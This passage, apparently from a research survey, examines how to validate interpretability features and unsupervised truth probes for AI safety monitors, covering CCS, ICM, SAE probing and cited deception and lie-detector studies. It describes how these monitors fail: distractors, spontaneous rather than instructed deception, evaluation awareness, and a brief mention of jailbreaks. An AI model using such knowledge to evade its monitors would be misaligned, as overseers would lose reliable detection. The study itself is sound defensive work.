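The frozen encoder is harder to judge because its decoder vectors are still trained on the data and might resemble those from another run. They would still not match under Paulo and Belrose's strict definition, which also requires similar encoder vectors.

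The check could fail in two ways. First, for their main results with the frozen decoder, Korznikov and colleagues drew the random directions from a distribution that imitates the real activations. Such directions concentrate in the parts of the space where activations vary most, so chance matches would be closer than 0.09. Second, if every run had the same starting weights, the frozen decoders would agree perfectly, as archetypal SAEs do before training.

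Retraining therefore complements the explanation score, at least as a way to detect random directions. Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 with a random-weight version also supports this, since stability fell in the random version but explanation scores could stay high. But a single-word feature can be both stable and easy to explain, so passing both checks doesn't make a feature useful for detecting deception.

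### Explanation scores and steering

If descriptions captured what features do inside the model, SAEs with better explanation scores should be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* with 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They steered each model with one feature at a time while it answered an instruction. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the intended concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one poor rating pulls it down sharply.

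They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Across all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298, so the SAE with the higher explanation score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

τ fell as the SAEs became less sparse, from 0.54 with about 50 active features to 0.18 with 160 or 320 and slightly below zero with 520 or more. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs of similar sparsity and averaged the results, τ was 0.17, and the uncertainty range included zero. Some of the overall relation may therefore arise because sparser SAEs do better on both scores.

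These figures compare averages for whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the best-explained features within one SAE are also the best for steering. Steering also tests whether a feature can change the model's output, but monitoring requires a feature that tracks a concept.

### Choosing features by their effect on the next token

Wang and colleagues suggest choosing steering features by what happens when a researcher amplifies them. Their rule starts with the model's probabilities for the next token and averages over the $k$ most likely ones:

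$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

The researcher calculates $C_2$ once normally and once with a single feature amplified, then ranks the features by how much $C_2$ changes in either direction. For example, if the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, $C_2$ is 1.04. If amplifying a feature changes them to 0.9 and 0.05, $C_2$ becomes 1.55, a change of 0.51.

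This needs no description or concept labels, but it can miss a feature that only changes which tokens are likely. For example, if "yes" and "no" swap probabilities, $C_k$ stays the same even though the model's answer has reversed.

The table gives the average steering scores, out of 2. The output score is an earlier rule that also selects features by their effect on what the model writes.

| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
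|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in $C_k$ | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, although the averages in their table work out to about 30%. They divided the ranked features into groups, tested each group for steering, and kept the best one for each SAE, so part of the gain may come from choosing a group after seeing how well it worked.

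After this selection, an SAE's explanation score no longer predicted how much its steering improved (τ = −0.07). Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features. However, they measured improvement as a percentage of each SAE's original steering score. An SAE that started low could gain a large percentage and still steer worse than the others, so this result doesn't show how explanation scores relate to steering quality after selection.

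### The same sentence in another language or script

A good explanation score shows only that a description works on text like the test passages. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether features described by their content respond to the same content in other languages. Serbian is especially useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert one into the other without changing the wording, so any difference in a feature's response must come from the script.

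Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, with paraphrases that native speakers had checked. The model was Gemma-3-27B. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope 2, and the feature descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. Karne selected features that were active at the end of both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose descriptions concerned content, not grammar or language. Karne then counted how often these features were inactive on other versions of the sentence.

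| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

A researcher who checked these layer 53 features only on English paraphrases would expect them to miss about 7% of cases, but they missed 35% in Serbian Cyrillic. One feature, described as "Olympic athletes", was active on three versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier but not on the Cyrillic version.

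The gap between English and Serbian is probably too large in this test, because Karne selected features that responded to the sentence in English and Russian. Neither Serbian script had that advantage, so the comparison between them is fairer. In layer 53, the features missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one. Karne suggests that the model was trained on less Serbian text in Cyrillic than in Latin, but had no direct data on the training text.

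The features did carry some meaning across languages. On average, 39% of the features active on either an English sentence or its Russian paraphrase were active on both, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. Karne points out that when one feature fails to respond, a more general one may respond instead. A monitor that used several related features might therefore miss less than these figures suggest, but Karne did not test this.

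Better descriptions alone would not solve the problem. The results were nearly the same with descriptions written by either of two language models, and they hardly changed when Karne included features whose descriptions were not about content. The failures therefore seem to come mainly from the features themselves, and reading the descriptions does not reveal them.

Researchers can also test whether a feature responds similarly to a text and its translation. This requires no labels for the concept, only knowledge that the two texts mean the same thing. The test could reveal that a supposed deception feature responds mainly to English phrasing. But a feature for a text's subject could also respond equally well in every language, so the test can't distinguish a deception feature from a feature for a subject that often comes up alongside deception.

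## Logical consistency as a test for truth

An explanation score judges a feature that someone has already found. Researchers can also start from a rule that a concept must obey, such as the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and search for a direction in the model's activations that obeys it. Burns, Ye and colleagues used the negation rule to look for truth without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They hoped to find what a model represents as true even when its answers are false, for instance because its training rewarded errors that people find convincing.

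### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts with yes-or-no questions. The researcher turns each question $q$ into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two is true, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. The language model processes both texts, $x^+$ and $x^-$, and the researcher records the activations $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$ at the last token.

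These activations differ in two obvious ways. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the researcher normalises the two groups separately by subtracting each group's mean:

$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-$$

Suppose an activation has two entries, one for the last word (1 for "Yes", −1 for "No") and one for truth (1 for true, −1 for false). "Are cats mammals?" gives (1, 1) when answered "Yes" and (−1, −1) when answered "No". "Are cats fish?" gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The mean is (1, 0) for the "Yes" texts and (−1, 0) for the "No" texts, so subtracting each group's mean from its activations sets the first entry to zero and leaves the truth entry unchanged. If the right answer to every question were "Yes", however, the means would be (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the subtraction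 would set the truth entry to zero as well.

The next step is to train a linear probe, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b)$, where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the questions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CCS} = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term, confidence, pushes the smaller probability towards 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The final answer is based on the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, which is 0.85 in the first case, so the answer is "Yes".

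Burns and colleagues expected this loss to identify truth because they thought few other features in a language model would give a low loss. A feature for animals, for example, should be about equally active on both texts about cats, so a probe that relied on it would give them about the same probability, and the loss would be high.

### Accuracy without labels

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, topic classification and common-sense reasoning. They left one model out of the averages because its training data included most of the datasets. On the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. A CCS probe trained on one dataset often worked on others, which suggested that it had detected something not specific to one task.

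In another test, the prompts began with absurd answers to other questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop, rather than the false answers. None of the tests involved a model that was trying to deceive anyone.

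Burns and colleagues also tested a method that ignores the consistency rule. They took the difference between the two normalised activations in each pair and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which these differences varied most. This method was right 70.1% of the time, which suggests that the consistency rule added little to accuracy. They concluded that truth is salient, meaning that the activations represent it strongly enough for an unsupervised method to find it easily. If so, both methods might find something else in data where truth is not the most salient feature.

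### A perfect score for any yes-or-no property

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Let $h(q)$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could be 1 when the correct answer is "Yes", or 1 when the question has an even number of words. Now take a probe with

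$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

The consistency term is $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. The confidence term is $\min\{h, 1-h\}^2$, which is also 0 because either $h$ or $1-h$ is 0. The loss can't be negative, so this probe is optimal, and its answer to every question is $h(q)$. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to assign 0 or 1 to 1,000 questions, and all of them give zero loss, but only one is correct.

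A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers imperfect probes. It considers a new probe that replaces $p$ with $1-p$ for both texts of each question in any chosen set. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, so the answer changes from "Yes" to "No", but the consistency term is still 0.01. The original confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards only probabilities near 0. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias and corrected it by taking the smallest of $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1-p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$. With that correction, the new probe has exactly the same loss as the original, so any pattern of answers is possible at that loss.

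The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training will find them. A linear probe can use only information that lies along a direction in the activations, and many arbitrary rules may not be represented that way. The probe that training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the optimiser. CCS will find truth if truth is the easiest property to find, but the loss doesn't ensure that it is.

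### Stray words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice by adding distractor words to film reviews. Each contrast pair described the same review as positive in one text and negative in the other. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. They trained CCS with 50 random seeds on activations from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and also tried PCA and k-means.

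Without the stray words, all three methods distinguished positive reviews from negative ones well. With the words added, their accuracy at this fell to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means instead separated the Banana reviews from the Shed reviews. Many of the CCS probes did the same, some with 100% accuracy. Others did not, even though the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

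Both texts in a pair end with the same stray word, so a probe that only detected "Shed" would give them equal probabilities, like the probe for animals, and fail the consistency rule. To get a low loss, the probe has to combine the word with the label, for example by giving a high probability to "positive" with "Shed" and to "negative" with "Banana". Chinchilla's activations evidently contained such a combination, and it was more prominent than the sentiment of the reviews. The sentiment was still there, since a probe trained with labels could find it.

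The second distractor, an expert's opinion, was more natural. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added after each review that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic correctly, except that she refused to say "company" because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't include her opinion of the text being tested. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies and the right answer for other topics. PCA and k-means were mostly right for both.

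The distractors did not always mislead the methods. The stray words had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Alice's opinion had a clear effect only when the prompt repeated it several times. When Chinchilla classified texts by topic, PCA and k-means found the right answers despite the stray words, because the answers were more prominent in that task. For a third model, T5-11B, the unsupervised methods did no better than chance on the same topics, although a probe trained with labels could solve the task. So the methods can miss a concept that the activations represent well if it isn't salient enough.

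Small changes to the prompt also affected accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy for Chinchilla rose when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. The researchers could tell which prompt was better only because they had the correct answers.

Adding more logical rules, such as rules about "and" and "or", might help, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would be enough. A language model has to predict what many kinds of people will write, so it probably represents the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous individuals, which can be as consistent as the truth. Burns had argued in 2022 that a model would have only a few such features, so someone could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. They therefore disagree partly about how many belief-like features a model has, and these experiments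 don't settle that. The experiments also don't prove that the probes tracked Alice's beliefs, because a probe could have got the same results by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the one in Alice's opinion.

### Agreement between methods

CCS looks for logical consistency and PCA looks for variation, so a researcher might take it as confirmation when they give the same answers. If two methods are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$ and make independent mistakes, they should agree with probability

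$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

If two methods are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of yes-or-no questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than this formula predicts in every case they examined. This may be because both methods tend to follow whatever is most salient, as the planted distractors suggest, and so can make the same mistakes.

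The value of agreement depends on whether the mistakes are independent. Three independent detectors that are each right 70% of the time have a majority that is right with probability

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

Three detectors that all respond to the stray word at the end of a review are right only half the time, and so is their majority vote. Yet they agree on every review, while the three independent detectors all agree on only 37%. Someone without labels who chose the group with more agreement would choose the useless one. Agreement between retrained copies of a model can mislead in the same way.

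Most real cases lie between these extremes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among $N$ voters, each right with probability $p$:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\left(1 + (N-1)\rho\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between whether one voter is right and whether another is. By this measure, $N$ voters are worth $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.25, three voters are worth two, fifteen are worth about 3.3, and no number of voters is worth more than four.

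Language models share many of their mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge the quality of other models' answers and found that the set of judges carried only about 3.5 judges' worth of independent information. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Using more capable models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors.

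Voting can still work when the voters make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues for consensus between models and finds that it becomes more accurate as their errors become less correlated, because the wrong answers scatter while the right ones match. It also identifies a minimum error rate, set by the cases in which every model gives the same wrong answer. Yes-or-no detectors have less to gain from scattering, because each case has only one possible wrong answer.

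Researchers had a related problem earlier with methods that estimate how much each input, such as a person's age or criminal record, contributed to a model's prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said that such methods often disagreed. In 86% of responses to a follow-up study, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to resolve the disagreement.

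A vote among the methods would not have helped much. On data about criminal defendants, the four gradient-based methods in the study fell into two pairs. The methods in each pair agreed strongly with each other and disagreed strongly with those in the other pair, so the result of a vote would have depended on how many methods of each type the researcher happened to include.

### Labels that predict one another

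Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, obtained much better results than CCS with a different kind of consistency. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), doesn't examine activations. It looks for a set of true-or-false labels for a whole dataset that the language model finds easy to predict from one another. For a dataset $D$ of texts $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

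$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\left(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\right) - I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the model can predict each label from all the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both marked true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose the dataset contains 20 solutions to maths problems. If the labels mark only the correct solutions as true, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other 19, and the logarithms of these probabilities would sum to about −2.1. With random labels, the probabilities would be nearer 0.5 and the sum would be about −13.9. The labels would also be easy to predict if every solution were marked as true, so the score needs a penalty for contradictions.

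The algorithm can't try every set of labels, so it starts by labeling a few examples at random, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

Wen and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on these labels with models fine-tuned on labels from people or answer keys, and with CCS probes. The table gives their accuracy on three tasks.

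| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Spotting misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) | 53.0% |

The comparison with CCS isn't entirely fair, because CCS trains only a linear probe while ICM leads to a fine-tuned model. ICM still comes impressively close to correct labels. The researchers suspected a mistake at first, so they reran the algorithm with the labels removed from the data files, and one of them repeated the work with separate code. They also used ICM to train a reward model, which scores answers during training, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant did about as well as one trained with professional human labels, though it was better on chat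 and safety and worse on maths and code.

The check for contradictions contributed less to this success than mutual predictability did. Removing it made the results on misconceptions only moderately worse. But on the task of choosing the better reply, the algorithm without the check nearly always gave every example the same label.

Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. They showed the model pairs of poems, only one of which contained the word "sun", and asked which was better. As they expected, ICM did no better than random guessing, because the model didn't already associate a poem's quality with the sun. ICM needs the concept to be salient to the model, meaning that the model would associate it with the task without being told to.

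*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) helps explain this by showing that, for a large dataset whose examples depend only weakly on one another, mutual predictability is close to the total log-probability of the labels when the model predicts them one after another. ICM therefore looks for roughly the set of labels to which the model assigns the highest probability. These labels can be correct for a maths problem, but they would not reveal someone's private taste in poems.

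*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports another success, on survey questions. The researchers asked a model separately about opposite answers, such as "Agree" and "Disagree", and checked whether it marked exactly one as true. It did so more often with examples labelled by ICM than with correctly labelled ones. This test measures consistency, which ICM is designed to produce, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy. The model's confidence also matched its accuracy about as well as it did with correct labels, which is stronger evidence.

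Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to the criticism of CCS, but labels that track an irrelevant feature can also be mutually predictable. For example, if half the texts ended in "Banana" and the other half in "Shed", labels based on the last word would be very easy to predict from one another. ICM is likely to work when the intended concept is the most salient one in the data, which was probably true of the three tasks in the table.

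### When truth is not the most salient feature

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, February 2026) tested these methods on data designed to be less favorable to them. Using two Llama 3.1 models, it compared CCS, PCA and a relative of ICM that needs less compute, in which the model labels examples and then uses those labels to guide the next round. It also tested whether a probe trained on an easy task with known answers, comparing the sizes of numbers, would work on harder tasks.

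They first tested salient features unrelated to truth. The models had to choose between two solutions to a maths problem. When the prompt added that a professor favoured one of the two, picked at random, the accuracy of most methods dropped by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a different verb tense changed it by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most because it was the most salient feature.

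Some failures occurred without any planted detail. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, the answers from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many PCA directions.

The second challenge was an unbalanced training set. The task was to detect sequences of computer commands that download and run malware, but 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe. When malicious cases are rare, false alarms are a serious problem for a monitor in use, and here the rarity also interfered with training. Only the probe trained on the easy number task had an AUROC above 0.75 for ranking safe sequences above malicious ones. Its AUROC was 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with the smaller one.

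When all the maths solutions in the training set were correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with a balanced set, as the earlier normalisation example suggests. When all the solutions were incorrect, they did as well as with a balanced set, or better, which surprised the researchers.

For the third challenge, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the opinions. The researchers measured this with a relative confidence:

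$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

where $G$ is the set of scores for the maths solutions and $X$ is an equal mixture of the scores for both kinds of text. If the solutions score 1 or −1 equally often and every opinion scores 0, the relative confidence is 100%. If the opinions also score 1 or −1 equally often, it is 50%. Every method without labels for the task itself stayed below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. A monitor built this way could therefore sound just as sure about an unanswerable question as about a sum.

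The researchers tried to improve the results by combining many probes, hoping that at least some would track truth, and by using the easy labelled task to guide the search or weight the probes. Both methods sometimes helped, but no combination was reliable across all three challenges. Combining probes by consensus favours whatever most of them already track, even if that is not truth.

Not all of the tests are realistic, and Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture of maths and politics is artificial. Some methods learned only to separate the two sources. But the researchers could see these failures only because they had labels, so the same failures could go unnoticed in a real application without them.

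### Which end means "true"

Even when CCS finds the right direction, it doesn't show which end means "true". If a probe gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, its mirror image gives 0.1 and 0.8 and answers every question the other way. Both probes have the same corrected loss. This is the second theorem applied to all the questions at once.

PCA has the same limitation. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, works with pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and finds the main direction of the differences between their activations. If $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, this direction depends only on

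$$\sum_i d_i d_i^\top$$

Swapping the two statements in a pair changes $d_i$ to $-d_i$, but the product stays the same. The calculation therefore gives an axis without using the labels, but it doesn't determine which end is "true". In Vicidomini's experiments, that choice required one further piece of information from labelled examples. Writing the pairs also required factual knowledge.

In the studies of CCS above, the researchers used the correct answers to make that choice. Burns and colleagues scored the test answers both ways and reported the higher accuracy, and Farquhar and colleagues also used the labels to decide. Canavan and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher AUROC. This is reasonable for testing whether a direction contains information about truth, but it prevents the reported accuracy from falling below 50% and slightly raises the score of a probe that guesses. On 400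 test questions, about the number Burns and colleagues used for most datasets, such a probe would score 52% on average. For someone using the probe without labels, the wrong choice would turn an accuracy of 90% into 10%.

Burns and colleagues suggested a way to tell, without labels, which end of a probe's axis means "true". If the axis tracks truth and the probe puts two statements at opposite ends, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" should give a false statement. The end where the probe places the combined statement is then the "false" end. They described this method only in principle. It also can't confirm that the axis tracks truth, because the same test on an axis that tracks Alice's beliefs would identify the end for statements she considers false.

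A few labelled examples are a simpler solution. If an axis separates true from false with 90% accuracy, a majority of five random examples correctly identifies which end means "true" 99% of the time. With 60% accuracy, this falls to 68%. But the examples have to resemble the cases in which the probe will be used. Vicidomini fitted an axis to affirmative statements from a small language model and found that it had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements. On statements containing a negation, the AUROC was 0.079, which means the axis usually ranked false statements above true ones.

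When Vicidomini combined affirmative and negated statements, the main axis lay close to the difference between their two truth directions, with a cosine of 0.959. One end of this axis corresponds to true affirmative statements and false negated ones, so labeling either end "true" is wrong for one of the two kinds. Someone who checked the axis only on affirmative statements would not see that it misclassifies negated ones.

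## Choosing features for a safety monitor with few labelled examples

A few labelled examples can show which end of an axis means "true". They can also test whether a feature meets a monitor's most important requirements: it is active when the behaviour occurs, is rarely active otherwise, and still works on new kinds of input. No label-free criterion measures any of this directly. A feature can reappear with every random seed and match its description, yet be inactive during the behaviour or active on thousands of harmless messages.

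### Why most alarms are false

Harmful messages are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that 1 message in 100,000 is harmful, and that a feature is active on 95% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones. Ten million messages would include 100 harmful ones, and the feature would catch 95 of them. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 1,050 would be real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

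$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of messages that are harmful, $r$ is the share of those that the feature catches, and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. Catching every harmful message would improve the result only to about 1 in 1,000. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000.

AUROC can hide this problem because it covers all thresholds, including many that would raise too many alarms to be usable. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) gives the example of a classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 1 in 100,000 prompts were harmful, about 1 in 3,300 of its alarms would be real.

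A second detector can check the alarms. If it has the same error rates as the feature in the first example and makes independent mistakes, about 90 real alarms and 1,000 false ones remain, so 1 in 12 is real. But if both detectors respond to the same irrelevant detail, the second will repeat the first one's false alarms.

### What 30 labelled examples can show

If a feature misses a share $m$ of harmful messages, it catches all of 30 independent examples with probability $(1-m)^{30}$. This is 5% when $m$ is about 0.095. A feature with no misses in 30 examples therefore has a miss rate below about 10%, with 95% confidence. One miss raises that limit to about 15%. The examples must be independent, so ten rewordings of each of three messages would provide much less evidence.

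Showing that false alarms are rare takes far more examples. If a monitor raises no false alarms in $n$ harmless messages, its false alarm rate is below about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 messages. Ordinary traffic can supply these, because nearly all of it is harmless and someone needs to read only the messages that set off the alarm.

Both limits assume that the examples resemble the messages the monitor will meet in use. This assumption can fail badly. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), lie detectors had overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 on two Llama models. They were nearly perfect when an added instruction had told the model to deceive, but when the model deceived without one, the AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.72, depending on the model and the training data. Thirty examples of instructed lies would therefore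 have given almost no indication of how well the detectors caught spontaneous ones.

Two test sets for the same behaviour can also give very different results. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes five deception probes, three of which reached an AUROC of 1.000 on data like their training data. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on one new dataset, but the best score on another was 0.706. In the training data and the easier new dataset, the honest and deceptive samples differed only in the instructions before the answer, while in the harder dataset the deception was in the answer itself.

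Thresholds can also fail to transfer. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a threshold set on one dataset did not suit another, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

### SAE features against supervised probes

Researchers hoped that SAE features would work better than probes on new kinds of input. A probe can use any detail that happens to separate its training examples, whereas a feature for harmful intent should depend only on harmful intent. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, taking the harmful and harmless requests from different public datasets, then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wordings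 meant to get around a model's refusals. Others contained a harmful request but only asked the model to do something innocuous with the text, such as put it in capitals.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature came close in some cases but did not match it. Combinations of five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did worse than the probe on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data helped, but the probe still did better.

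Some of the loss came from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. On familiar prompts, a probe trained on the original SAE's reconstructions scored 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the real activations, but on new prompts it scored 0.048 lower. Information that hardly matters on familiar data may therefore matter much more when the input changes.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison with 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. They looked for conditions that might favour SAE features:

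- few training examples, from 1,024 down to two
- unbalanced classes, with 5% to 95% positive examples
- wrong labels, with up to half of them flipped at random
- a change in the input between training and testing, such as a different language

For each dataset, they chose the SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a classifier to them. For the first two conditions, they tested whether adding this method to five ordinary ones improved test performance when the best method was picked using validation data. On average it did not, even with very few training examples. For the other two, they compared an SAE classifier directly with an ordinary probe, and the SAE classifier did worse on average.

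A feature that works well on one kind of input can perform much worse on another. One feature identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because the feature was not active on the French phrase.

The results also depended on how strong the comparison method was. When both methods used only the last token of a text, SAE classifiers won on 2.2% of the datasets. In a test on 60 datasets, letting the SAE classifier use the whole text raised its share of wins to 19.6%, but that share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probe could use the whole text too. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes a pattern in which promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative.

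Later work on deception had similar results. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared SAE features with ordinary activations for detecting lies by Gemma-2-27B. The features did equally well or slightly worse on most datasets. The main exception was a setting that pressured the model to cause harm, where the features improved some scores.

The dictionary may not contain a feature for what the monitor needs to detect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found a direction in Gemma-3-1B that helped predict whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. No single SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with that direction. Most features whose activity differed strongly between the two kinds of prompt reflected formatting.

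Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, disputes what such comparisons show about SAEs. Marks argues that even a perfect set of features might not make a classifier generalise better, and that a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which to keep. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something like this on three tasks, using a language model to rank eight features by the relevance of their descriptions. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on changed inputs by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, but they concluded that the third needed all eight. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the change of input. Marks's objection is about whether SAEs find real concepts, so someone who has labels and needs a detector still has good reason to start with a probe.

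### Where SAE features helped

SAE features were most useful for finding faults in the labelled data. In the Google DeepMind study, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before the main comparison, so the ordinary probe probably looked better than it would have without the SAE.

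Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A feature for full stops and other punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. They could also find the fault with an ordinary probe by looking at the text on which it was most active.

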